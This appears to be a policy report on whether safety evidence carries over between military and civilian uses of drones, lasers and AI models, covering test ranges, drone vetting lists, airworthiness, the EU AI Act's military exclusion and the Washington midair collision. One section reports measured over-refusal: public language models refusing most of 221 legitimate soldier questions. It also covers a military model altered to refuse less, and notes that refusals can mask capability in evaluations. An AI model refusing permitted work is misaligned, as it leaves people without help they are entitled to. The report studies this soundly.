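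Export law also affects who may attend a test. In the United States, giving a foreign national controlled technical information counts as an export even if nobody leaves the country. Letting that person inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works can also count. Watching a drone take off would rarely reveal that much, but helping to repair its navigation computer might. Civil sites at universities employ many foreign engineers, so they may have to schedule military work separately or keep some staff away from it.

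Military users worry about uninvited observers. Massaro acknowledged that adversaries could collect images of tests from above, a risk that may grow as drones intrude over more bases. When the Army published a photograph of a missile demonstration at the Moroccan range, it blurred the companies' names and logos. Civil sites have a similar problem with trade secrets. In both cases, the product's owner may let others use the range but not see the results.

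Responsibility for an accident can also be hard to assign. Suppose a company's drone hits a farmhouse after range staff jam its signal. The company designed the drone, the staff jammed it, and the range's managers decided how close to the farmhouse it could fly. At the FAA's sites, the legal position also depends on the purpose of the flight, because the sites act as public aircraft operators for government work and as civil operators for private clients. A contract can divide the cost of damage in advance, but it is less likely to settle who investigates or whether the regulator and the army both see the findings.

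### The airspace closure over El Paso

In February 2026 American agencies used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, a city of nearly 700,000 people, before the FAA was satisfied that it was safe for other aircraft. On the night of 10 February the FAA closed the city's airspace for what it said would be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to change course, according to Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*.

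Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to drones from Mexican drug cartels. Three people familiar with the events told Kim and colleagues that it resulted from the Pentagon's plan to test a laser against such drones. DW reported that the Pentagon and the FAA had arranged to discuss the laser on 20 February, but that the military went ahead without waiting. The FAA then stopped flights.

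Customs and Border Protection personnel fired the laser, which the agency had borrowed from the Pentagon. Their target turned out to be Mylar balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Ding (2026) reports in *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* that the Pentagon had let the agency use the laser without notifying the FAA. The FAA evidently knew about the plans in general, so it seems to have lacked notice of that particular use.

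The early accounts relied on anonymous sources, but the agencies' later actions support them. In March the military announced laser tests to "specifically address FAA safety concerns", and it would hardly have needed those tests if cartel drones had been the only problem.

A second incident followed on 26 February near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. Soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone that seemed threatening but belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The agency had not told the military task force on the border about the flight. The FAA closed the airspace there too. The law requires the military to notify the FAA formally when it acts against a drone in American airspace, but that notice would not have helped the soldiers identify the drone's owner.

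On 7 and 8 March, evaluators from the FAA and other agencies tested a counter-drone laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 from its maximum effective range. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would shut itself off. At one point it shut down unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles away. The tests also collected data on the danger to pilots' eyes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*.

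Civil and military officials worked together at White Sands. The FAA's concerns determined what the testers measured, and the FAA used the results in its own safety assessment. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser, with its safety controls, did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". It also signed an agreement with the Pentagon to continue coordinating.

The agencies have not released the agreement, so outsiders cannot check what they decided about distances, visibility or aircraft that send no signal. Military officials said that the laser did not fire when tested with several types of aircraft, including unknown ones, but the published accounts don't give the number of trials. The tests also addressed only the danger to aircraft. An automatic shut-off that recognises airliners would not have prevented the mistake at Fort Hancock, though better communication between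 two agencies might have.

GAO had already advised the FAA to prepare for such disputes. It recommended that the FAA's strategy for integrating drones reflect how the agency would assess the effects of counter-drone technology, and the Department of Transportation agreed. A joint test before anyone took the laser to the border would have cost little more than the joint test in March.

### Speed, access and safety

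There is little direct evidence that sharing test ranges makes autonomous systems safer. Public arguments for sharing them are mostly about speed and access. The Army has set no target for accidents, but its Redstone Test Center in Alabama aims to arrange some small drone tests within 48 hours, according to The War Zone's *Army Scales Back Barriers To Access Its Top Testing Ranges*.

Some of the time saved comes from doing fewer checks. The War Zone also reports that the Army has extended the expiry dates of some safety releases, which are formal findings that troops can use equipment safely, and has waived evaluation for systems it previously judged low-risk. This may be sensible for a drone that has flown safely hundreds of times, but it is riskier for software that has changed since its last evaluation.

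Faster access could still improve safety by letting engineers find faults earlier. Major General Patrick Gaydon, who runs the Army's test command, describes the process as "fly, fail, fix, fly". In Alaska, several companies improved their systems within four days of seeing them fail. That trial measured performance under jamming, but a drone that can't keep to its route also endangers people nearby. The example supports realistic testing more than sharing a range, since a company with its own range and permission to jam could have learned the same thing.

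Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues helped to build LINA, a shared Swiss facility for testing autonomous systems. In *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles*, they want scientists and regulators to treat test sites as scientific instruments. They argue that AI develops within months while aviation rules take years, so regulators need quick, repeatable evidence from realistic conditions. Their reasoning is plausible, but the paper does not measure how many accidents such sites prevent. LINA is a civil project whose partners include a drone delivery company and the Swiss air traffic control service.

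The clearest evidence on data sharing comes from a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that the FAA and the Army had not shared safety data about the many close calls around Reagan National Airport, and neither had dealt with the risk. Both aircraft had crews, so the accident is not evidence about autonomous software, but it shows that two organisations can use the same airspace for years while each sees only part of a danger.

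To find out whether sharing a test range helps, researchers would have to follow similar products after they left the range and compare those from shared sites with the rest. They would need accident records from civil regulators and the armed forces, which are the data the two sides share least. Counting crashes at the ranges would not be enough, because developers take their least reliable designs there to fail away from the public, so a good range may have more crashes than a bad one.

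## Does safety evidence from one use hold for the other?

If a delivery company has flown a drone for thousands of hours without a crash, an army that wants the drone would like to skip some of its own tests. How many it can skip depends on how closely its missions resemble the delivery flights and whether its version of the drone is identical.

### What a clean test record proves

A test result describes how a system behaves in particular operating conditions. On the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical maturity, a system reaches level 7 once its developers have a prototype working in an operational environment. But Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system at that level can still fail when its inputs differ from its training data.

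Testers can conclude less about a drone's safety in conditions where they have flown it for fewer hours. Suppose they fly a drone for T hours without a failure. If it fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the probability of no failures in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. That probability is 5% when λ is about 3/T, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/T. After 3,000 failure-free hours in normal conditions, the upper bound is 0.001 failures per hour, but after 30 such hours under jamming it is 0.1, or one failure every ten hours.

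Now suppose an army expects enemy jamming for 20% of its mission time.

| Conditions | Clean test hours | Upper bound per hour | Share of mission | Contribution to mission bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3,000 | 0.001 | 80% | 0.0008 |
| Jamming | 30 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.0200 |
| Whole mission | | | | 0.0208 |

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 21 times higher for the mission than for normal flying. Over ten hours of flight, the mission bound allows for a 19% chance of failure, compared with 1% for normal flying. Almost all of the mission bound comes from the jammed hours. Another 3,000 failure-free hours of normal flying would lower it only to 0.0204 failures per hour, while another 30 failure-free hours under jamming would lower it to 0.0108. An army that adopts a system with a good civilian record should therefore use its own test time on the conditions that civilian testers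 left out.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant within each condition, which is doubtful for jamming because an enemy will switch to whatever works best. It also assumes that the drone stays the same, and an update to its navigation software could make the earlier hours irrelevant. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the army can be at least 90% confident, rather than 95%, that both hold. The results are upper limits on the failure rates, not estimates of them, so the drone may fly just as well under jamming, but 30 hours are too few to show it.

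If nobody has tested the drone under jamming, which is common, the calculation gives no upper bound. American forces used no jamming in a large technology trial in Indiana in August 2025, according to Defense One's *Ukraine is helping the US catch up with modern warfare—for now* (2025). Ukrainian operators had struggled to use drones from the American company Skydio when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

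*Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) describes two attack drones that failed at the Pentagon's jamming trial in Alaska in June 2025. One repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. With these failures, the 3/T formula, which assumes no failures, would no longer apply, and the upper bound would be higher.

### Repeating the same test in new conditions

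Civil and military users can share test methods even if they cannot share every result. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has led work on more than 50 standard test methods for remotely operated robots on land, in the air and at sea. Buyers have used them to set requirements for more than $70 million worth of ground robots for firefighters, bomb squads and soldiers.

Each method combines a cheap apparatus that anyone can build, a script for the operator, a measure of performance and a definition of failure. The operator might have to repeat a task ten times without the robot getting stuck or its control software crashing. Because every site builds the same apparatus, a fire brigade can compare its results directly with an army's.

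Ten repetitions without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure rates above about 26% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The tests are more useful for comparing robots and finding recurring faults.

NIST's drone tests also let users measure the effect of operating conditions. Testers start in an indoor netted enclosure, where they control the wind and light, and where satellite signals are weak or absent. They then move the same apparatus outdoors and finally into a realistic training exercise. The drop in performance between the enclosure and the exercise shows how much the surroundings matter. NIST's *Pocket Guide for Aerial Drones* (2023) includes tests in light and darkness, with and without satellite navigation.

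According to NIST, a US national standard for public safety drones now draws on these methods and uses ten of them to assess pilots. A fire brigade and an infantry unit could share the apparatus, the procedure and the indoor scores. The brigade would then have to repeat the tests in smoke, and the infantry under jamming. Both would also have to test their own operators, because people control these robots and the scores depend partly on their skill. For the same reason, a good score is weak evidence of how the machine would behave if software took over from the operator.

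### Lists of vetted drones

The Pentagon's Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) Cleared List, launched in 2020, helps troops and government agencies find commercial drones they may buy. In November 2025 it contained at least 39 drones and 165 components, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2025), which transferred the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency the following month.

Vetting focuses on security and where the parts come from. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*, officials examine who owns and controls the manufacturer. Approved assessors take the drone apart and compare its parts with the manufacturer's list, and they have found counterfeit parts and wiped chips of unknown origin. They also examine passwords and firmware, the software built into the hardware, and find an average of about ten vulnerabilities per drone.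 The Pentagon has sometimes watched the drones fly as well. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that it made its selections in early 2025 after three days of flight demonstrations in California.

DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026) warns buyers that clearance is not evidence of airworthiness and applies to only one configuration of a drone. If the owner changes the radio, payload or firmware, an assessor has to review the drone again. Chris Bonzagni, who helped set up the list, told Albon that having to prove compliance after every upgrade had hampered innovation. Reassessment is slow, but new firmware can introduce the kind of flaw that assessors look for.

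Green UAS is a similar scheme for civilian buyers, run by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI. Reviewers check device security, how users prove their identity, and supply chain risks, according to the University of Tulsa's *UTulsa performing critical reviews of products seeking Green UAS certification*. In July 2025, DRONELIFE reported that drones with Green certification would go onto the Blue list automatically, so the Pentagon would accept civilian security evidence without repeating the work. This is reasonable because a police force and an army using the same drone both want to keep intruders out of its radio.

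Blue clearance also matters to civilians, because many federal and state grants require or favour it when police and fire departments buy drones. But according to DRONELIFE, some Blue drones may lack Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, and this limits their use outside the military. A fire department could add a transmitter, but that change might take the drone outside its cleared configuration. The department would also need separate evidence that the drone flies safely.

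### Two routes to airworthiness

The US Air Force hoped to save civil regulators more work with Agility Prime, a programme it launched in 2020 to test electric aircraft, including air taxis that take off vertically. According to Janes' *US Air Force hopes military flight certification of Agility Prime aircraft*, Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, expected the Air Force's "stamp of approval" to encourage the FAA to follow its lead.

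The Air Force's own engineers spent more than a year assessing Beta Technologies' ALIA against a military airworthiness handbook before they let people fly it in the programme (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force awards first airworthiness approval for human flight*). But some approvals had a narrow purpose, such as Joby Aviation's first, in December 2020, which covered government-sponsored test flights (AFRL, *As AFWERX Agility Prime celebrates two years*). The Air Force later received a Joby aircraft of the same design as the company's planned commercial air taxi, and Joby said the test data would help the FAA (Vertical, *Joby delivers eVTOL air taxi to U.S. Air Force*).

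In October 2023 the Air Force and the FAA agreed to share flight-test data. The FAA expected the data to inform its certification work, standards and airspace plans, according to Tresslar's *AFWERX Prime, FAA agree to share flight-test information*. By then the Air Force had awarded more than $345 million in contracts to 36 developers.

The data did not replace civil certification. In July 2026 Joby still had work to finish before it could start the flight tests that count towards FAA approval, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported that on 1 December no electric vertical-takeoff aircraft had an FAA type certificate, the formal approval of a design. The sharing may still have saved time, but it is hard to know how much without a similar programme in which the two agencies did not share data.

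The Air Force also had to ask whether the aircraft suited its own missions. Reim's *AFWERX Says Agility Prime eVTOLs Lack Range, Shifts To Hybrid* reports that, after four years of testing, it concluded that battery-powered models lacked the range it needed. Joby had flown 154.6 miles in a 2021 test, which would be plenty for a trip across a city. That measurement is as valid for an air force as for an airline, but the range would satisfy only the airline. Aviation Today's *AFWERX Agility Prime to Take Hit in FY 2026 Budget* (2025) reported that the Air Force was preparing to ask for money to wind the programme down.

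General Atomics took a different approach with the MQ-9B, a large military drone that it designed from the start to meet NATO's published airworthiness standard. The company's years of experience flying the MQ-9A Reaper were not enough to meet that standard, so it added protection against lightning, fire and ice, and a structure that tolerates damage and fatigue. Engineers tested the airframe against bird strikes and for the equivalent of 120,000 flight hours, three times its expected life, and produced more than 140,000 pages of technical data. The work took 11 years and cost over $500 million, according to General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025). The company has a commercial interest in stressing how hard this was, but an outside body, Britain's Military Aviation Authority, judged the result.

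The authority certified the British version, called Protector, on 29 April 2025. The Royal Air Force may now fly it without geographic restrictions, including over populated areas. In November 2023 the defence ministry told Janes (2023) that the drone needed this certificate to operate as required across the country, and that it expected the certificate in 2024.

The certificate covered the drone's flight safety but not its readiness for combat. Testers still had to check that weapons would separate from it safely, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons*. The Royal Air Force's wider test programme was continuing in May 2025, according to Shephard Media's *UK RAF’s Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year*.

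General Atomics made later changes to its drone easier to test by keeping mission software strictly separate from the software that keeps the drone in the air. Engineers should therefore be able to update a sensor without repeating all the tests of the flight controls. The company developed the flight software to a standard that makers of civil airliners also use.

### When armed forces can afford to crash

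Applying military safety evidence to civilian use raises an extra problem, because armed forces may accept losses that a civil regulator would not. In July 2025 the Pentagon reclassified small drones as consumables, according to the KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025). An American official told Defense One that crashes of cheap drones during tests were what "fail fast and cheap actually looks like". A foreign intelligence official said that several LUCAS attack drones had veered off course, exploded on launch or failed to take off. The US command in charge declined to confirm this and said such reports were not typical.

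An army testing cheap drones on an empty range can reasonably accept crashes. A commander might be satisfied if one flight in 100 ended in a crash. At the same rate, a delivery company making 1,000 flights a day over a city would have ten crashes a day. A civil regulator could still use the army's crash rate, provided it applied its own stricter limit.

But the army may not have collected the information that the regulator needs. If it treats drones as expendable, it has little reason to investigate every loss, and it may never recover a drone that comes down in enemy territory. A one-way attack drone is designed to crash into its target, so its record includes no landings. The regulator would also want to know how well the drone avoids other aircraft and what happens to people below when it fails, and an army flying over a battlefield may not have measured either.

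For some hazards, military evidence is better than civilian evidence. Few civilian testers are allowed to try jamming, for example. If a military drone has held its course under jamming for hundreds of hours, that should reassure a delivery operator who worries about losing the satellite signal.

### Public and government versions of an AI model

A government agency may use a different version of an AI model from the one available to the public. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that handle classified information. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models understand intelligence documents better and "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports, citing a person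 familiar with the models, that they can run in top-secret environments.

Anthropic said that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. Testing the altered models is better than assuming that the public version's results still apply. But the announcement includes no scores, and tests designed for public use may not cover the intelligence work that Anthropic altered the models to do.

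OpenAI took a different approach in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it provides models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems alongside them, and does not supply versions with the "guardrails off". Outsiders should therefore be able to learn more from public tests of refusals about this deployment than about one with an altered model. They would still learn little about what happens when officers connect the model to classified databases and planning tools. With access to planning tools, the model could act on a false answer that in a chat window may mislead one reader.

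The best public evidence on altered models comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for military use. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. They also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models.

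| Model | Refused, veterans' questions | Refused, AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6% | 27.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0% | 78.5% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, trained for military tasks | 96.7% | 77.4% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, altered to refuse less | 29.0% | 17.4% |

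The bottom three rows describe one family of models. EdgeRunner trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military tasks, which hardly affected its refusals. When the company then altered the model specifically to refuse less, its refusal rate fell by about two-thirds, while its performance on other military tasks dropped by only 2% on average. Tests of the original model would therefore have given a nearly correct estimate of the altered model's abilities but a badly wrong estimate of its refusals.

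Refusals can also change without anyone retraining the model. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as many of the veterans' questions with its reasoning mode on as with it off. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a blank response to 12.8% of them, probably because of separate filters that a military customer could ask the provider to remove. Two agencies could therefore buy the same model and see it behave differently.

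EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models frustrate soldiers, and it wants military models that never refuse. The veterans considered all its questions legitimate, so a low refusal rate on them is no evidence of how the altered model would respond to an unlawful request, which a military lawyer would presumably want it to refuse.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found far fewer refusals with another set of military questions. They used AI models to turn American rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions. People then checked the answers and removed violent wording that might trigger a safety filter. None of the 21 models tested refused more than 1.7% of the questions. DeepSeek R1, which both groups tested, had refused about a quarter of the veterans' questions.

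The two studies are compatible because FitzGerald and colleagues looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues tried to avoid triggering refusals so that they could measure knowledge of the rules. An official who saw only one of the results could badly misjudge how often soldiers would get an answer. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the individual scores are dated, but the choice of questions is likely to keep affecting results.

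### Which findings are likely to carry over

Evidence about a model's raw capability is the most likely kind to carry over from public to government use. If the public version can find a serious flaw in a piece of software, the government version built from it probably can too, and access to more tools may make it more capable. Refusals can hide a capability during a test, so evaluators learn more from versions with reduced safeguards, which CAISI often receives. Tests of the public version are therefore better for estimating the government version's minimum capability than its maximum.

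Khlaaf and colleagues argued that fine-tuning leaves a commercial model's weaknesses in place, so some security flaws should carry over as well. A flaw in the public version is a good reason to check the government version. The absence of known flaws is much weaker evidence, because an agency may connect the model to software that the public testers never saw. Similarly, a weak password found in a drone matters to every owner, but a clean assessment applies only to the configuration that the assessor examined.

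Accuracy on military tasks needs its own tests. Johns and colleagues note that civilian safety benchmarks cover problems such as toxic language and misinformation, but not the rules of engagement. On their three-option questions, average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. A high score would not prove that a model could help a commander follow the law, because recognising the right rule from a list is easier than noticing during an operation that the rule applies.

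A model's rate of false statements in civil use may not hold for classified work either. Classified reports use unfamiliar abbreviations and describe events that do not appear on the public web, so a model that summarises news articles well could do worse with them. Agencies may also retrain a model on their own data. Browne and Bailey warn that retraining can make a system unready even if it was ready when the armed forces first deployed it.

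Language models are harder to retest selectively than the MQ-9B because, unlike the aircraft, they do not separate safety-critical software from mission software. Training a model to handle intelligence reports could also change how it handles medical questions or hostile instructions. The developer therefore cannot assume that any earlier test result still holds, although it can repeat a sample of the tests.

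NIST's method for drones suggests a way to check whether safety evidence from the public model holds for the government version. Testers could put the same questions to the public model, to the government version, and to the government version connected to its real tools and data. A difference between the first two sets of scores would show the effect of the government's alterations, and a difference between the last two would show the effect of the tools and data. The developer could run most of the tests on the public model, but someone with a security clearance would have to run the rest.

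## How laws treat a system that changes between military and civilian use

When an army lends a drone to the police, they may use it in conditions that its military testers never tried. Whether the police must check it again depends on how the law treats the change of use. Some laws exclude military uses completely. Others exempt armed forces but require governments to consider the safety of civilians who share the same space, and a few apply the same rule to everyone.

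### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act is the main example of full exclusion. Under Article 2, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or governments sell, supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on whether the organisation is public or private. The Act therefore does not cover a contractor that flies a drone for an army, or a company that builds one only for soldiers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2022), had complained that an early draft left it unclear whether the exclusion covered a company that developed such a product without a government order.

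The word "exclusively" limits the EU AI Act's military exclusion. A company that sells the same product to armies and police forces is not selling it exclusively for military purposes, so it has to comply with the Act, as Recital 24 confirms. Without that limit, a maker of civilian software might have avoided the Act's requirements by also selling to one military customer.

Under the recital, when a military system moves to civilian use, the new user is responsible for compliance. This rule has a weaker legal basis than it seems, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, and Article 2 does not mention systems that change use. A court would probably still find from Article 2's wording that the law applies to a system lent to the police, since the system is no longer in exclusively military use. It is less certain that the court would give the police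 all the responsibility described in the recital.

### A surveillance drone on loan to border police

Suppose an army owns a surveillance drone whose software spots people from the air and follows them. The table shows how the exclusion applies to several uses of the drone.

| Use | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The army watches enemy positions | No | Nobody |
| Border police borrow the drone for a month | Yes | The border police |
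| Soldiers fly it for the border police | Probably, because the purpose is policing | Unclear: the army or the police |
| Soldiers search for flood victims | Yes, but probably with few duties | The army |
| The maker sells it to both armies and police | Yes, except for the armies' own use | The maker and the police |

The Act applies to the flood search because humanitarian work is a civilian purpose under Recital 24. But the heaviest requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not clearly include searching for survivors. It does include software that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people. Lending the system to the border police would therefore trigger requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

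Most of those requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Scope, definitions and most bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on sexual images made without consent and child abuse images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including border control | 2 December 2027 |
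| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

Border police who borrowed the drone in December 2026 would have to obey the bans, including the limits on live facial recognition in public places, but would not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

A transitional rule could delay compliance further. If a high-risk system is already in service when the requirements start, they apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Suppose the army bought the drone in 2026 and first lent it to the police in 2028. It is unclear whether its years with the army would count as earlier service. If they did, the police could use the drone until August 2030 even if it didn't meet the requirements.

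A government might also try to keep the loan outside the Act by calling border surveillance a matter of national security. Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a Verfassungsblog essay, that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The essay also cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that EU law still applies when a government's security measures impose duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act's exclusion is broader because it also covers private organisations, but a future ruling could narrow it.

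The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans favour a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They also place the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency, within the Act, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* reports. Whether the Act applies would therefore be clearer for an army that lent its drone to Frontex than for one that lent it to a national force.

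### A general-purpose model sold to a defence ministry

The military exclusion in Article 2 covers only "AI systems". The same article includes general-purpose models in the Act's scope, and its research exemption covers "AI systems or AI models". Lawmakers evidently could have included models in the military exclusion if they had wanted to.

A developer that sells one model to both the European public and a defence ministry must still meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It must document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks. A targeting aid that the ministry builds on the model stays outside the Act, so a civilian regulator could examine the model but not the targeting aid.

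The Act does not settle whether a developer's duties still apply when the developer supplies a model only to the ministry. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover the sale, so the duties apply. But the ministry could reply that Article 2 also protects member states' powers over national security, and that the reasons for excluding military systems apply equally to military models. If the developer altered a public model for a security agency, someone would also have to decide whether the altered version was a separate model.

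A ministry that trained its own model and never supplied it to anyone else would probably avoid the problem, because the Act covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market. The separate military models that Khlaaf and colleagues suggest might be more secure, but they would therefore leave civilian regulators with even less to inspect.

### Critics and defenders of the exclusion

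Critics complain mainly that regulators assess these systems too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Besliu that once a system enters civilian use, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected data and trained it. Military training data may be classified, gathered without consent or skewed towards combat. Ajanovic also objects that many such systems are designed to treat people as potential threats, and he expects them to keep doing so when the police use them. His example is surveillance tools built to find terrorists that authorities later use to monitor street activism.

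In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) expect most repurposed military systems to count as high-risk. They doubt that anyone can guarantee that the new users will comply. They also doubt that the law of armed conflict can replace civilian rules, because international tribunals act years after the harm, if they act at all.

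Defenders of the AI Act's exemption can point out that exempt systems still face other rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". He thinks national sovereignty prevents the EU from supervising military AI centrally the way the Pentagon does, but governments can choose to adopt shared European standards.

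Constantino and van der Linden criticize the exclusion but supply one of the better arguments for it. The Dutch law on the intelligence services already requires accurate and complete data, trustworthy algorithms and human involvement. Parts of the AI Act require similar things, so applying the Act as well might add little in the Netherlands. The argument is weaker for countries whose intelligence services have a poor record, where a common European law would matter most.

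The two sides are partly discussing different risks. A procurement standard may ensure that a drone finds its target reliably, but Ajanovic is worried about the people the drone watches. The Dutch law covers more of that concern, but it applies only in the Netherlands.

Neither side has much evidence about actual transfers. Besliu describes two projects that the European Defence Fund supports. FaRADAI received €18 million to develop AI that works with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN received €13.5 million to automate the defence of military networks. Companies in both projects also develop technology with civilian uses. One of them, HENSOLDT, said that nobody had used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But no EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that transfers are rare.

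An army could answer part of the criticism without giving up its exemption. If it kept records of its training data and tests in the form the AI Act requires, it could show them to a security-cleared inspector before lending the system to anyone.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also lets governments choose not to apply the convention to national security work, on the understanding that this work still respects international law, including human rights law, and their democratic institutions.

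According to Constantino and van der Linden, a December 2023 draft would have exempted only activities that protect "essential" security interests. The final text dropped "essential", which avoided a dispute over the word's meaning but widened the exemption.

The convention has no equivalent of Recital 24. Unless the government relied on the national security exemption, the convention would probably cover a drone lent to border police, because policing a border is not national defence. But it directly binds only governments, not manufacturers or police forces, and it does not specify who should check a military system before its first civilian use.

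### Due regard in aviation

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international civil aviation law, does not apply to state aircraft, which Article 3 defines as aircraft used in military, customs and police services. But governments that joined the convention must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft. Each government decides what this requires, because the convention sets no minimum distance, equipment list or test.

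The EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, also exempts aircraft while they are doing military, customs, police, search and rescue, firefighting, border control or coastguard work. National governments must ensure that these flights take account of the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, that the aircraft stay safely separated from others.

The army's loan to the border police therefore brings the software that spots people under the EU's AI Act, but the drone's flights remain exempt from the EU aviation regulation, because border control is on the same list of exemptions as military work. The flights would lose that exemption if the army rented the drone to a mapping company. The company would then need evidence that the drone met civil rules, which the army might not have.

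Governments can reduce this problem by opting in, because the regulation lets a member state apply the regulation's rules on airworthiness, crews, air operations or drones to some or all of the exempt activities. That country's army could then prepare evidence in the civil format from the start, which would make a later loan or sale easier. It could also face some AI requirements indirectly. The European Union's July 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. Software that keeps a drone away from other aircraft could be such a component, but software that searches for people on the ground normally would not.

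The opt-in is voluntary, so a government that expects its military drones to fail civil standards can leave them out. But it does not conflict with national control of defence, as a mandatory EU rule would.

### The collision over Washington

The United States has a narrower military exemption in its rules on broadcasting an aircraft's position. Since January 2020, aircraft near its busiest airports have had to transmit their location automatically through a system called ADS-B Out. Military aircraft on sensitive government missions do not have to.

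On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter that was not broadcasting collided with an airliner about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. The collision, mentioned earlier, killed 67 people. The helicopter pilot was taking an annual evaluation with night vision goggles. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the investigators' analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). She said the exemption applied because the Pentagon considered the helicopter's route and landing sites sensitive.

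The crew probably tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have started the transmissions, although the Army instructed crews not to change modes in flight. The helicopter still did not broadcast, because the transponder's settings were wrong and probably had been since the Army installed it in April 2023. The Army missed the fault when it checked the transponder after installation, and it had no routine for checking again.

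The investigators concluded that the missing broadcast "did not contribute to this accident". Radar was still tracking the helicopter, and the broadcast would have made little difference to the timing of the controller's conflict alert. The airliner could not have used the signal because it lacked ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's positions.

The NTSB mainly blamed other causes. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). According to Homendy, a helicopter following the river's eastern shore at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner approaching that runway. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

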